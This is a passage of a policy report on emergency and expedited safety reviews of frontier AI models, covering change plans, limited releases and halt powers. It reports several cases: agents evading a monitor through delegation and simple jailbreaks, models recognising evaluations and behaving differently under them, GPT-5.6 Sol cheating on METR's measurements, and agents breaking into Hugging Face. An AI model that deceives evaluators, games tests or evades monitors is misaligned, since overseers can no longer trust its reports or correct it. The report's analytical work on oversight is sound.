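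There is some evidence that such access is worth more than extra days. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitoring missed all the work agents delegated to other agents, and simple jailbreaks reliably fooled it. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, planned two days at OpenAI to investigate how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. They stayed for six days, and their AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts cost roughly $400,000, but they still could not query the model involved.

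Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators work inside the companies continuously. This would also suit an emergency track, because evaluators who already know a developer's systems could spend a short review testing them instead of learning how they work.

### Models that recognize tests

Extra tests are also less useful if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best.

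A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic looked for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity. Anthropic found them in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

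The paper also proves that averaging results across test-like and real settings can hide the difference between two models. If one model behaves well in every test-like setting and badly in every real one, and another behaves well half the time in both, each averages 50%, however many runs testers do. Testers can tell the models apart only by comparing results between the two settings.

In the paper's worked example, a model deceives its users in 5% of tests, below the limit of 10%. If recognizing that it is being tested lowers the model's deception rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. Another 25 days of the same tests would give a more precise estimate of the test rate but no information about the rate in real use.

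The evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's thoughts about being tested led to more covert misbehavior. This is fairly strong evidence because the researchers changed the model's reasoning rather than just observing it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

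A drop in how often a model mentions being tested is hard to interpret. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges in its card that Sol may notice tests less often, or may notice them without saying so.

More realistic tests help with part of the problem. AISI's researchers copied the tools and message format of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to imitate an AI company's internal system. On ordinary coding tasks, models could hardly tell the imitation from real use. The best one was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models still rated it as more test-like than real use. This may be partly unavoidable, because such an opportunity looks suspicious anywhere. AISI can reuse the imitation, so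 most of the time spent building it need not fall within a review.

OpenAI uses a different method, in which the new model writes the last reply in real conversations that users had with the previous model. Sol rarely reasoned about grading in these conversations. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the estimated rates of bad replies typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. But old conversations can't show what a model would do in a situation that no user has yet created, such as an unusual emergency on a hospital network.

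Models can recognize alignment tests, so cutting the tests would lose little detection in the rule. But if the tests catch few flaws, the full review is weak too. Suppose it finds only 20% of serious flaws and the shorter review finds 15%. With the other invented figures unchanged, shortening the review raises expected harm by only $25 million, to $425 million. The sensible response is to limit access more strictly on both tracks.

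### Arguments for an emergency track

People who defend computer systems sometimes need the best tools immediately. In June OpenAI said that a government-run preview like GPT-5.6's should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. In July it argued that blocking too much is itself a security risk, since attackers can use other models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is right about the hospital vendor, because the vendor's attackers won't wait for a review to finish.

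The best reply is that defenders can get early access without an emergency if every review includes a stage for trusted partners, as GPT-5.6's did. This works well for organizations that are already on the list. De Mooy puts the number with access at roughly 100 and notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. A company that sells records software to hospitals could easily be left out. An emergency rule would then be useful mainly for adding that company within a day, which is a much smaller change than creating a second review process.

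A planned exception should also work better than an improvised one. Sexton describes how the government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June after another company found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. In that case officials were stopping a release, but they would have the same difficulties speeding one up without a plan, because they would have to choose the tests, the conditions and the people in charge all at once, probably with little time.

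However, officials will use a written exception more often than one they have to invent, because it is easier to use, as the EPA did with its exemptions for sulfoxaflor. An official who has to break a rule openly may think harder than one who only has to fill in a form. Limits on renewal reduce the danger of overuse but don't remove it. In the United States, where the ordinary review is voluntary, a developer that wants to help a hospital tomorrow can legally do so, but fear of the government's reaction holds it back. A short public statement of what officials will accept in an emergency might be enough.

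### Arguments against an emergency track

Pressure to approve is greatest when mistakes would do the most harm. In an emergency, officials are tired, short of information and afraid of being blamed for doing nothing, and the systems a faulty model would harm are already in trouble. One example is hydroxychloroquine, which the FDA authorized within a day.

But officials face the pressure in any emergency, whether or not a track exists. If there is no track, they may waive the whole review. A track lets them point to a minimum that they set in calmer times, as the FDA could with its requirement of two months' follow-up for vaccines. An emergency track for AI would need a similar short list of tests that nobody can waive. For the hospital vendor, these might check whether the model stays inside its sandbox and whether it destroys data. The tests would have to be quick and ready to run, or officials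 would soon find reasons to skip them. The list also gives little protection if the officials under pressure can rewrite it.

The other objection is that a fast ordinary review may make the emergency track unnecessary. One tracker cited by R&D World (2026) put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days so far in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A 30-day review takes up most of that gap, so developers will push for a shorter one whether or not there is an emergency. If the ordinary review took two weeks, an expedited one might save ten days, but the government would have to maintain a second set of rules and police their abuse.

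Whether a faster ordinary review is worth it depends on how it became faster. If an agency cuts tests for every model, it loses evidence on many releases that nobody needs in a hurry. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten models a year go through the shorter review from the earlier example, and that waiting for each would have cost only $1 million a day. Releasing each model sooner gains $25 million but adds $150 million of expected harm, so the net loss across all ten is $1.25 billion a year. Keeping the full review and making rare exceptions would be much better.

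If the time saved came from more staff, parallel work and test software built in advance, the objection is much stronger, because the only way left to go faster is to drop or postpone tests that officials had judged worth keeping. Some urgent cases would remain, such as a model waiting behind four others. Reviewing that model first would not remove any tests.

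## Fixed products and changing capabilities

A safety review tests one version of a model, with one set of tools, at one moment. The approval then stays in force for weeks or years, and three kinds of change can undermine it in that time:

- The developer alters the model, for example by training it further and switching to a new checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.
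- The weights stay the same, but the model gets a better scaffold, more tools or more computing power for each task.
- The product stays exactly as it was, but attackers, defenders or rival developers do something new.

An AI service can go through all three in a month.

### A new checkpoint

Britain's AISI has published results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. Its main test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete control, that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the first checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber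 capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

These numbers don't prove that the model became twice as good, because if the two checkpoints were equally able, luck alone would produce a gap of three or more successes on The Last Ones about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, because the earlier checkpoint never finished that simulation. Neither result shows that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms.

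The two checkpoints also had the same name, so an official who approved "Mythos Preview" in April would have had no reason to review it again in May. AISI warns that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier AI can do.

How much of an old approval still applies depends on what the developer changed. If the extra training only taught the model to refuse more requests, testers could repeat the safeguard tests and keep most of the other results. If it taught the model to write better code, they would have to repeat the cyber tests too. A reviewer therefore needs the developer to report each new checkpoint and explain how it was trained. Even an honest explanation is only a rough guide to which tests to repeat, because training has side effects. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to be more persistent, and says this led to the cheating that spoiled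 METR's measurements.

### The same weights in a better harness

The clearest evidence on harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. People can solve every game. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, got the lower score with its Standard harness. This harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model retains only the notes it writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for Astra. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

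The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" for 62.7% and "high" for 99.9%. A fairer comparison keeps the setting constant:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The harness therefore made a difference of 36 points at one setting and 45 at another. Astra did better in OpenAI's adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at full effort.

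The better harness was also cheaper at every setting, so limiting how much users can spend on each task would not have worked here as a way to limit the model's abilities.

The two scores don't show that Astra improved over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the news site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol was scored in the standard harness. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, so the gap is poor evidence of how much a harness would help someone attack a hospital.

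GPT-5.6 Sol has a gap similar to Astra's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two features in Sol. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six with OpenAI's harness. This is OpenAI's own account, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra make it believable.

More computing power has a similar effect. AISI usually limits models to 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text, on each of its shorter cyber tasks. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

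Tools are the hardest part to specify, because a list of permitted tools does little to define what was approved if one of them lets the model write others. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness with a sandbox where it could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict patrols.

Reviewers who want to know how dangerous a model could become should test it in the best harness they can get. The approval should then name the weights, harness, tools and computing limit. De Mooy wants federal review to also cover systems of several models, including which models call which others, what data they can reach and how a failure could spread. She would hold whoever assembles such a system accountable, as well as the company that trained the weights. Holding the assembler accountable matters most for downloadable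 weights, since their developer doesn't control the harness.

### The same product in a changed world

COVID-19 antibody drugs stopped working without changing, because the virus changed. A fixed AI model can also become more or less dangerous as circumstances around it change. If someone publishes a reliable jailbreak, filters that passed every test a month earlier may be useless. The same model can do less harm once software vendors fix the flaws it can exploit.

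GPT-5.5, a rival model, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. Once a comparable rival is on sale, a developer has less reason to keep the older model from attackers or to rush it to defenders.

Officials can't easily predict how soon this will happen. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. The estimate could be far off because it rests on few models and only six tasks of eight hours or more. But approvals whose length was based on the November figure would probably have lasted too long.

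Repeating the original tests does not reveal changes of this kind, because the model would get the same scores. Somebody has to separately collect information about the new jailbreak or the rival's release.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve some future changes to a medical device when it approves the device itself. The manufacturer describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan. It can then make them without a new application, though other changes may still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

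StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists three parts that a plan must have:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for making and testing them
- an assessment of their impact

The plans cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, so they don't cover correcting a spelling mistake on a screen.

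ArteraAI Breast is a recent device with a plan. It uses scanned images of tumor tissue, the patient's age, the tumor's size and whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes to estimate the risk that the cancer will spread to distant parts of the body within 5 and 10 years. According to FDA records, the agency received the application on December 19, 2025, and cleared the device 136 days later, on May 4, 2026.

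The algorithm is locked, so it does not learn from new patients, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The plan lets the company add other FDA-cleared scanners and file formats after checking that they work with the software. It does not cover retraining the algorithm or using it on another type of cancer.

Even a new scanner can be worth covering in a plan. When three laboratories ran the same 50 samples through the two scanner models already approved, the software put 25 in the high-risk group with one model and 24 with the other, so at least one sample's risk group depended on the scanner. The study deliberately included some borderline cases, so such differences are probably rarer among ordinary patients.

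The FDA wrote the plan into the approved use of an earlier device, ArteraAI Prostate. That use includes scanners that have passed an assessment under the plan, and Artera says it can add such scanners without further submissions to the agency.

Artera's plan covers the equipment around a fixed algorithm, so it is closer to a plan for a new harness than to one for a new checkpoint. It works because the range of scanners is small and it is simple to check that the software gives the same answer for a slide whichever machine scanned it. An AI developer could write a similar plan for a higher computing limit, promising to repeat certain cyber tests and to go ahead only if the score rises by less than an agreed amount. A plan for "any new tool" would be useless, because nobody can choose the right tests before knowing what the tool does.

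### Annual flu vaccines

Flu vaccines show how an agency can approve a regular change to the product itself. The virus mutates constantly, so each February experts convened by the World Health Organization recommend strains for the next northern winter. Manufacturers put the new strains into a vaccine they are already licensed to sell and make it by the same process. The FDA approves the update without a new trial of whether the vaccine prevents flu. The European Union used to require small annual trials, but dropped the requirement about a decade ago because the trials revealed little.

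A quick update can still arrive too late. In 2014, just after experts chose the strains for the flu vaccine, a different version of one strain began to spread. That winter, the vaccine reduced doctor's visits for flu by only about 19%.

Manufacturers and officials had practiced this procedure every year, and it was also useful in an emergency. On September 15, 2009, the FDA approved four vaccines against a new pandemic flu virus, about five months after scientists had identified it. The FDA treated the vaccines as strain changes to existing ones, so they did not need emergency authorization.

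That precedent supports agreeing on change plans for AI in ordinary times. However, the FDA can skip the large trial because decades of experience suggest that a new strain leaves the vaccine's safety much the same. Nobody has comparable evidence that a model's other abilities stay the same after another month of training, and AISI's results for Mythos Preview suggest they may not.

### Modified systems and models in the EU

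The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A company must repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the company did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or gives the system a new purpose. If a system continues to learn after its sale, changes that the company determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

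Suppose a company sells software for screening job applicants. If its first assessment covered monthly retraining on new applications, within stated limits, the company can retrain within those limits without another assessment. If it starts to market the software for choosing which employees to dismiss, it needs a new assessment. A customer who makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's legal duties, so a developer is not responsible for everything that others do with its product.

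The weakness is that a company assessing its own system under the Act could write a permissive plan and then accept it itself. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a device maker's plan before approving it.

General-purpose models come under different rules. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treated the original developer's later training as part of the same model's life cycle, so the developer's duties continue from one version to the next instead of restarting. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵. Few companies use nearly that much to modify a model, and a company could remove a model's refusals with far less.

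The EU's voluntary code of practice is better suited to small but important changes. Developers that sign it promise to update their report on a model when they have reason to think their safety argument no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power per task, as well as serious incidents and developments that cast doubt on the original tests. Developers must also generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has changed their view of the safety argument. These promises cover all three kinds of change, but the developer has to notice the problem first.

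### Continuous authorization at the Pentagon

The Pentagon has a separate procurement pathway for software, designed for products that keep changing. Since 2020, programs on this pathway have had to deliver something useful within a year of first receiving funds, and new versions at least once a year after that. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the instruction that took effect in September, calls for continuous testing with periodic independent checks by government testers. Officials must also set performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, confirm before deployment that the system meets them, and monitor them while it is in use.

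An ordinary authorization to operate judges a system's security mainly at one point in time. In a February 2022 memo, Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), the Pentagon's senior information security officer set out an alternative. Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* describes how it works:

1. The system must already have an ordinary authorization, with no security findings rated "High" or "Very High".
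2. Assessors examine the platform on which the team builds its software, the team's procedures and its skills.
3. If the Pentagon's chief information security officer approves, the team can release updates that stay within agreed risk limits.
4. Automatic alarms go off when a security measurement crosses a set threshold, and specialists investigate.
5. A serious problem leads to a review, after which the security officer can revoke the continuous authorization. The system can then return to its ordinary one, with the approval of the official who granted it.

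Outside testers must also try to break into the system every year. The continuous authorization has no end date, but it lasts only while the team keeps the risk at the required level.

This procedure relies largely on trust in the team and its methods, because the team will write most of the software after the assessment. That makes sense for ordinary code, since scanners can check each update for known flaws within minutes. AI models have no check as dependable. A new checkpoint could give soldiers worse advice without triggering any security alarms, because bad advice is not a security breach. The benchmarks required in September could fill part of this gap if they measure the right behavior. They will have to run quickly if the Pentagon is also to meet its goal of deploying new models within 30 days of release.

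Continuous authorization also does little for a product that has never had approval. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's CSET research center, notes that people describe the ordinary process as slow, ineffective and duplicative. It finds that reforms have barely touched the first half of the process, where new commercial vendors lose the most time. A developer entering its first emergency would be in the same position as those vendors.

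### Regulating the developer

If reviewers cannot keep up with every version, they could supervise the company instead. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that frontier AI rules apply to large developers rather than particular models. It suggests, for example, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI.

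Their best argument concerns what counts as a new model. Developers combine, retrain and scaffold existing models all the time. Counting every small adjustment as a new model would overwhelm the company with paperwork, but a looser definition may miss an adjustment that matters. Thresholds based on training compute have the same problem. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, although it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a California bill of that year.

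Under one version of the proposal, a covered company would report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in its models, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or risk of severe harm. The same rules would apply whether the company called the change a new model, an update or a new harness.

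Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, but a drug maker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it has left the factory. Supervising the company also covers risks that no test of a model would find, such as poor employee vetting or a stolen training method.

One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience of treating connected companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. Another objection is that dangerous models may come from smaller companies. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, rules for the biggest spenders would not be enough, and Ball and Ramakrishnan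 concede that they have no very good answer to how governments should regulate smaller companies.

Their proposal also lets companies judge which of their own decisions are major. OpenAI tripled a model's score by enabling two settings, and says the low score had puzzled it. It might not have thought the settings worth reporting until it saw the result. Such a jump would eventually appear in the regular reports, but perhaps months after users had the new version.

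In 2017 the FDA began a pilot with nine companies, including Apple and Samsung, to see whether it could vet makers of medical software and then review their products more lightly. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new legal powers to run such a program properly.

For an emergency track, vetting the developer would be most useful before a review begins. If officials had already checked a company's security, monitoring and record-keeping, they could spend the few days of an expedited review on the model. They would still have to test it, because a careful company can produce a dangerous model.

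### A new tool on day 10

In the hospital example, suppose the vendor's engineers receive the model on day 0 under a three-week emergency permission. The model reads source code in a sandbox and proposes patches, and a person approves each one. By day 10 a good patch is ready, but installing it at several hundred hospitals is slow. The developer offers a tool that would let the model log in to hospital servers, install the approved patch and check that the records software still runs.

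The weights have not changed, so the results on finding flaws and writing patches remain useful. The results on whether the model stays inside its sandbox do not cover the new setup, because the model would work outside the sandbox with valid passwords. A mistake that an engineer would have caught on a screen could now shut down a hospital's records system.

If a one-time approval names only the model, the engineers can use the tool that afternoon, and nobody has to test it. If it names the weights, scaffold and tools together, the developer has to apply again. If that takes eight days, the engineers install the patch by hand until they get the tool on day 18, only three days before the permission ends.

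With a change plan, officials would have decided on day 0 how to treat the most likely additions. A tool that only reads which version of the software a hospital is running might need a one-day test, so the engineers could have it on day 11. The plan might allow the installation tool in stages. The model would use it for two days on a copy of a hospital server, then for three days at five hospitals with an engineer watching, and at the remaining hospitals from day 15. The plan could cover this tool only because anyone could have foreseen that a patch would need installing. If nobody had thought to include it, the developer would have to make the same application as under a one-time approval and wait until day 18.

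Under continuous review, evaluators already work with the developer and can see the model's activity as it happens. The developer tells them about the tool on day 10, and the model starts at one hospital that evening. It may open only the records program's folders. Suppose it opens a folder of patients' letters on day 12. An alarm cuts off the tool, and the engineers restore the day 0 setup while the evaluators investigate.

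Continuous review gets the tool into use faster than any option except the careless version of one-time approval, and it can catch faults that appear only in real use. But it makes a working hospital the test site, and its alarms cover only behavior that somebody thought to watch for. A monitor like the one METR tested at Anthropic in March might miss what happened after the model passed its login to another agent. The evaluators, logs and alarms must also be in place before the emergency. For a three-week permission, a staged change plan looks best, with a one-time approval of the complete setup as a fallback if there is no time to write a plan.

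### Freezing a version

An emergency reviewer can avoid many of these problems by freezing the product. The permission would cover one checkpoint, one scaffold, one list of tools and one computing limit. The engineers would be using the system that the testers examined, and a fault found at one hospital would be a useful warning to the others, as a fault in one MRAP was to crews of the same type. The developer could keep updating its public service while running the frozen copy separately.

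A frozen version soon falls behind the newest one. If a leading developer releases a frontier model about every 49 days, there is roughly a 40% chance that a newer one will appear during a three-week permission. That matters little to the hospitals, because the old model still repairs their software as well as it did before. In an emergency that lasts a year, the frozen version could be seven releases behind, while attackers use newer models. A long permission therefore needs a schedule for replacing the model and a short review of each replacement, with the old version available until the new one passes.

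The freeze should also let the developer make the system more restrictive at any time. If someone publishes a jailbreak on day 5, the developer should be able to tighten a filter or remove a tool immediately and inform the reviewers afterward. Loosening a filter or adding a tool would first require the reviewers' agreement. A tighter filter can block vulnerable code that the engineers need the model to read, so they should be able to reach someone at the developer who can restore the tested version the same day if that is safe.

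## Limiting and withdrawing an early release

A frozen model is easier to supervise when only a few people can use it. Officials who have shortened a review can make up for some of the missing evidence by limiting who uses the model, for what and for how long, and by keeping the ability to withdraw it. In 2026 American developers put such limits on three major releases, and the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already in use.

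### What each limit can replace

Limiting an early release to chosen users mainly makes up for missing tests of the safeguards. If the only users are 20 engineers whom the hospital software vendor can name, a weak filter matters much less, and most of the search for jailbreaks can wait. The developer still has to test the model's own behavior before the early release, because a model that deletes the wrong files will do so even when the engineer using it is honest.

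This protection weakens as the list of users grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance in any month of misusing the model or losing control of an account. With 20 engineers, the chance of at least one such incident in a month is about 0.2%. If 50 organizations each give 200 employees access, it is about 63%. A list of trusted organizations therefore needs a cap on how many people in each one can use the model.

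Limiting the task makes up for missing tests of other abilities if the developer builds the limit into the product. A scanner that accepts only the vendor's code gives users little chance to try anything else. If users instead get a general chat window and a contract forbidding other uses, they can still use the untested abilities.

Logging helps the developer notice misuse, and if the model turns out to write faulty patches, engineers can use the logs to trace the ones they have installed. But somebody has to read the logs, and logging doesn't replace any test before release. In this case the logs would also describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so the developer should guard them about as closely as the model's weights.

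An end date limits how long an undiscovered fault can do damage. It works best when access stops unless officials act to extend it. Urgently bought military equipment, by contrast, stays in service by default while officials decide what to do with it.

### Glasswing, GPT-5.6 and Astra

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the company judged the model too dangerous for the public and gave it to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and major technology companies, and to the US government. Anthropic chose the partners itself. The model reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that people had missed for decades.

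Glasswing benefited far more people than had access to the model. When Mozilla's engineers used it to repair Firefox, everyone who updated the browser was safer. The hospital vendor's engineers could likewise protect several hundred hospitals with one patch. If each hospital had written its own software, each would need its own access, and limiting access to a short list of users would do much less good.

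Anthropic widened access about two months later, in June, when it opened Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with added safeguards for public use.

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government wanted it to. The company started a limited preview on June 26 and told the government who its partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch bad news and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as quickly as possible. The Center for American Progress quotes a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

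It is unclear what defenders gained from having the model 13 days before everyone else. There is no public account of what officials learned between June 26 and July 8 that changed their minds, so another developer could not use the case to predict how long its own preview would last.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with some of its abilities restricted. According to its launch announcement, a limited set of organizations got the model on September 3, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a program called Daybreak. It is too early to say how much this has helped defenders.

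Restricting abilities lets people who want help with a spreadsheet use the model while a dispute about hacking continues. But it relies on the filters, because the model every user reaches still has the restricted abilities. A jailbreak could give those abilities to anyone, whereas Glasswing's list of partners would have kept strangers out even if the filters had failed. Developers therefore can't postpone the search for jailbreaks when they restrict abilities, though they can postpone much of it when they restrict users.

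A shorter review could allow a limited release first and then widen it in steps. The initial permission should state what evidence would justify each step. For example, the hospital vendor's engineers might get the scanner first, followed two weeks later by engineers at other medical software companies if the share of its patches that failed was below an agreed limit. Without such a rule, the timing of wider access will probably depend on how impatient the developer is or how cautious an official is.

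### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new models and worked with officials to reduce the risks. It then released Fable 5 to the public. Within days, officials received reports that users could override its safeguards and get help with cyberattacks.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it switched off both models worldwide. According to the law firm, the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model.

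On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Published accounts say the episode, which began on June 12, lasted 18 or 19 days, depending on whether both the first and last dates are counted. Some users may have waited longer, because the June 30 decision only allowed Anthropic to begin restoring access.

Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. That order made sense if officials doubted the filters, because vetting the users made up for weaker safeguards. Anthropic could perhaps have kept vetted users connected throughout if it had already had a way to identify them. It later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data.

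Export controls were a poor fit for the problem because the directive covered only foreign nationals, and an American who gets around a filter is just as dangerous. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so the directive led to a shutdown for everyone. If the company could have verified nationality, it could have complied while leaving the model available to American criminals.

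The shutdown also cut off people who were using the models for ordinary work or defense. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access. Anthropic worked with officials to address their concerns rather than challenge the controls in court. That may have brought the models back sooner, but Anthropic, the company most affected, never got a ruling on whether the directive was lawful.

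Nobody outside the government can tell whether the shutdown prevented an attack. Officials may have had good reason to fear one, and if so, 18 days without the model was a small loss by comparison. But because they never explained why they lifted the controls, the next developer doesn't know what to fix.

The hospital vendor could receive the 90 minutes' notice halfway through testing a patch. Permission for an early release should therefore include a plan for losing access to the model. The engineers would save their work, switch to an older model, and know which finished patches they could still install. The developer should also be able to cut off some users without cutting off everyone.

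### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Anthropic could comply within 90 minutes because both models ran on machines it controlled. A user of a hosted model sends a request to servers run by the developer or a partner company and gets back an answer. The developer can refuse the request, close the account, tighten a filter or stop running the model, and users have no copy of the model to run instead.

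Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can copy them and, with suitable hardware, run them without contacting the developer or train them further to remove the model's refusals. The developer can take down the original download page and revoke the license, but this only affects people who haven't downloaded the weights yet or who obey licenses, and the people officials most want to stop are the least likely to delete their copies.

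Legislation has the same difficulty. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model, is unusually broad in the copies it covers. An order would extend to later versions made by modifying the weights, and to models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs after the order. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had downloaded the weights a month earlier and modified them would apparently not be bound, even though the order's terms would cover the modified model.

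Switching off a hosted model stops new use of it within minutes or hours, which is usually what officials need while they investigate. But it doesn't remove malicious code the model has already written or prevent people from running stolen weights.

An expedited review should therefore be open only to hosted releases. Before approving one, reviewers should watch the developer switch the model off for one customer and then for everyone, since a shutdown procedure that nobody has tried may not work. The developer could publish the weights after a full review. Reviewers should not treat a few weeks of trouble-free hosted use as evidence that the weights are safe, because people who download the weights can remove the filters and account checks that the hosted version had.

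Excluding downloadable weights creates two problems. A hospital under attack may disconnect from the internet and lose access to any hosted model, and foreign users have reason to worry about relying on a service that the US government can shut off. To address the first problem, the developer could install a locked copy on a server at the vendor's office and keep control of the machine. The second is a good argument for open models in general, but it doesn't justify releasing one on less evidence.

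### Three proposals for a halt power

The June directive relied on export controls because Congress has never given anyone a specific power to halt a dangerous AI model. Three proposals would create one. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the Commerce Department. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give it to the Department of Homeland Security, which would act through CISA. The third is in Americans for Responsible Innovation's legislative blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

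| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | an imminent risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage | an incident that has already happened, such as loss of control, hiding from a monitor, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | a model that has caused severe harm or risks causing it |
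| Duration | up to 45 days at first, then up to 90 days at a time | no end date | 72 hours, or longer if the government goes to court |
| Appeal | a hearing at the Commerce Department, then a court after a final order | reconsideration by the department, and a petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days | a quick court ruling on the government's request, then ordinary appeals |
| Status in early December 2026 | in a House committee, with a rewrite under way | in a House committee | no bill |

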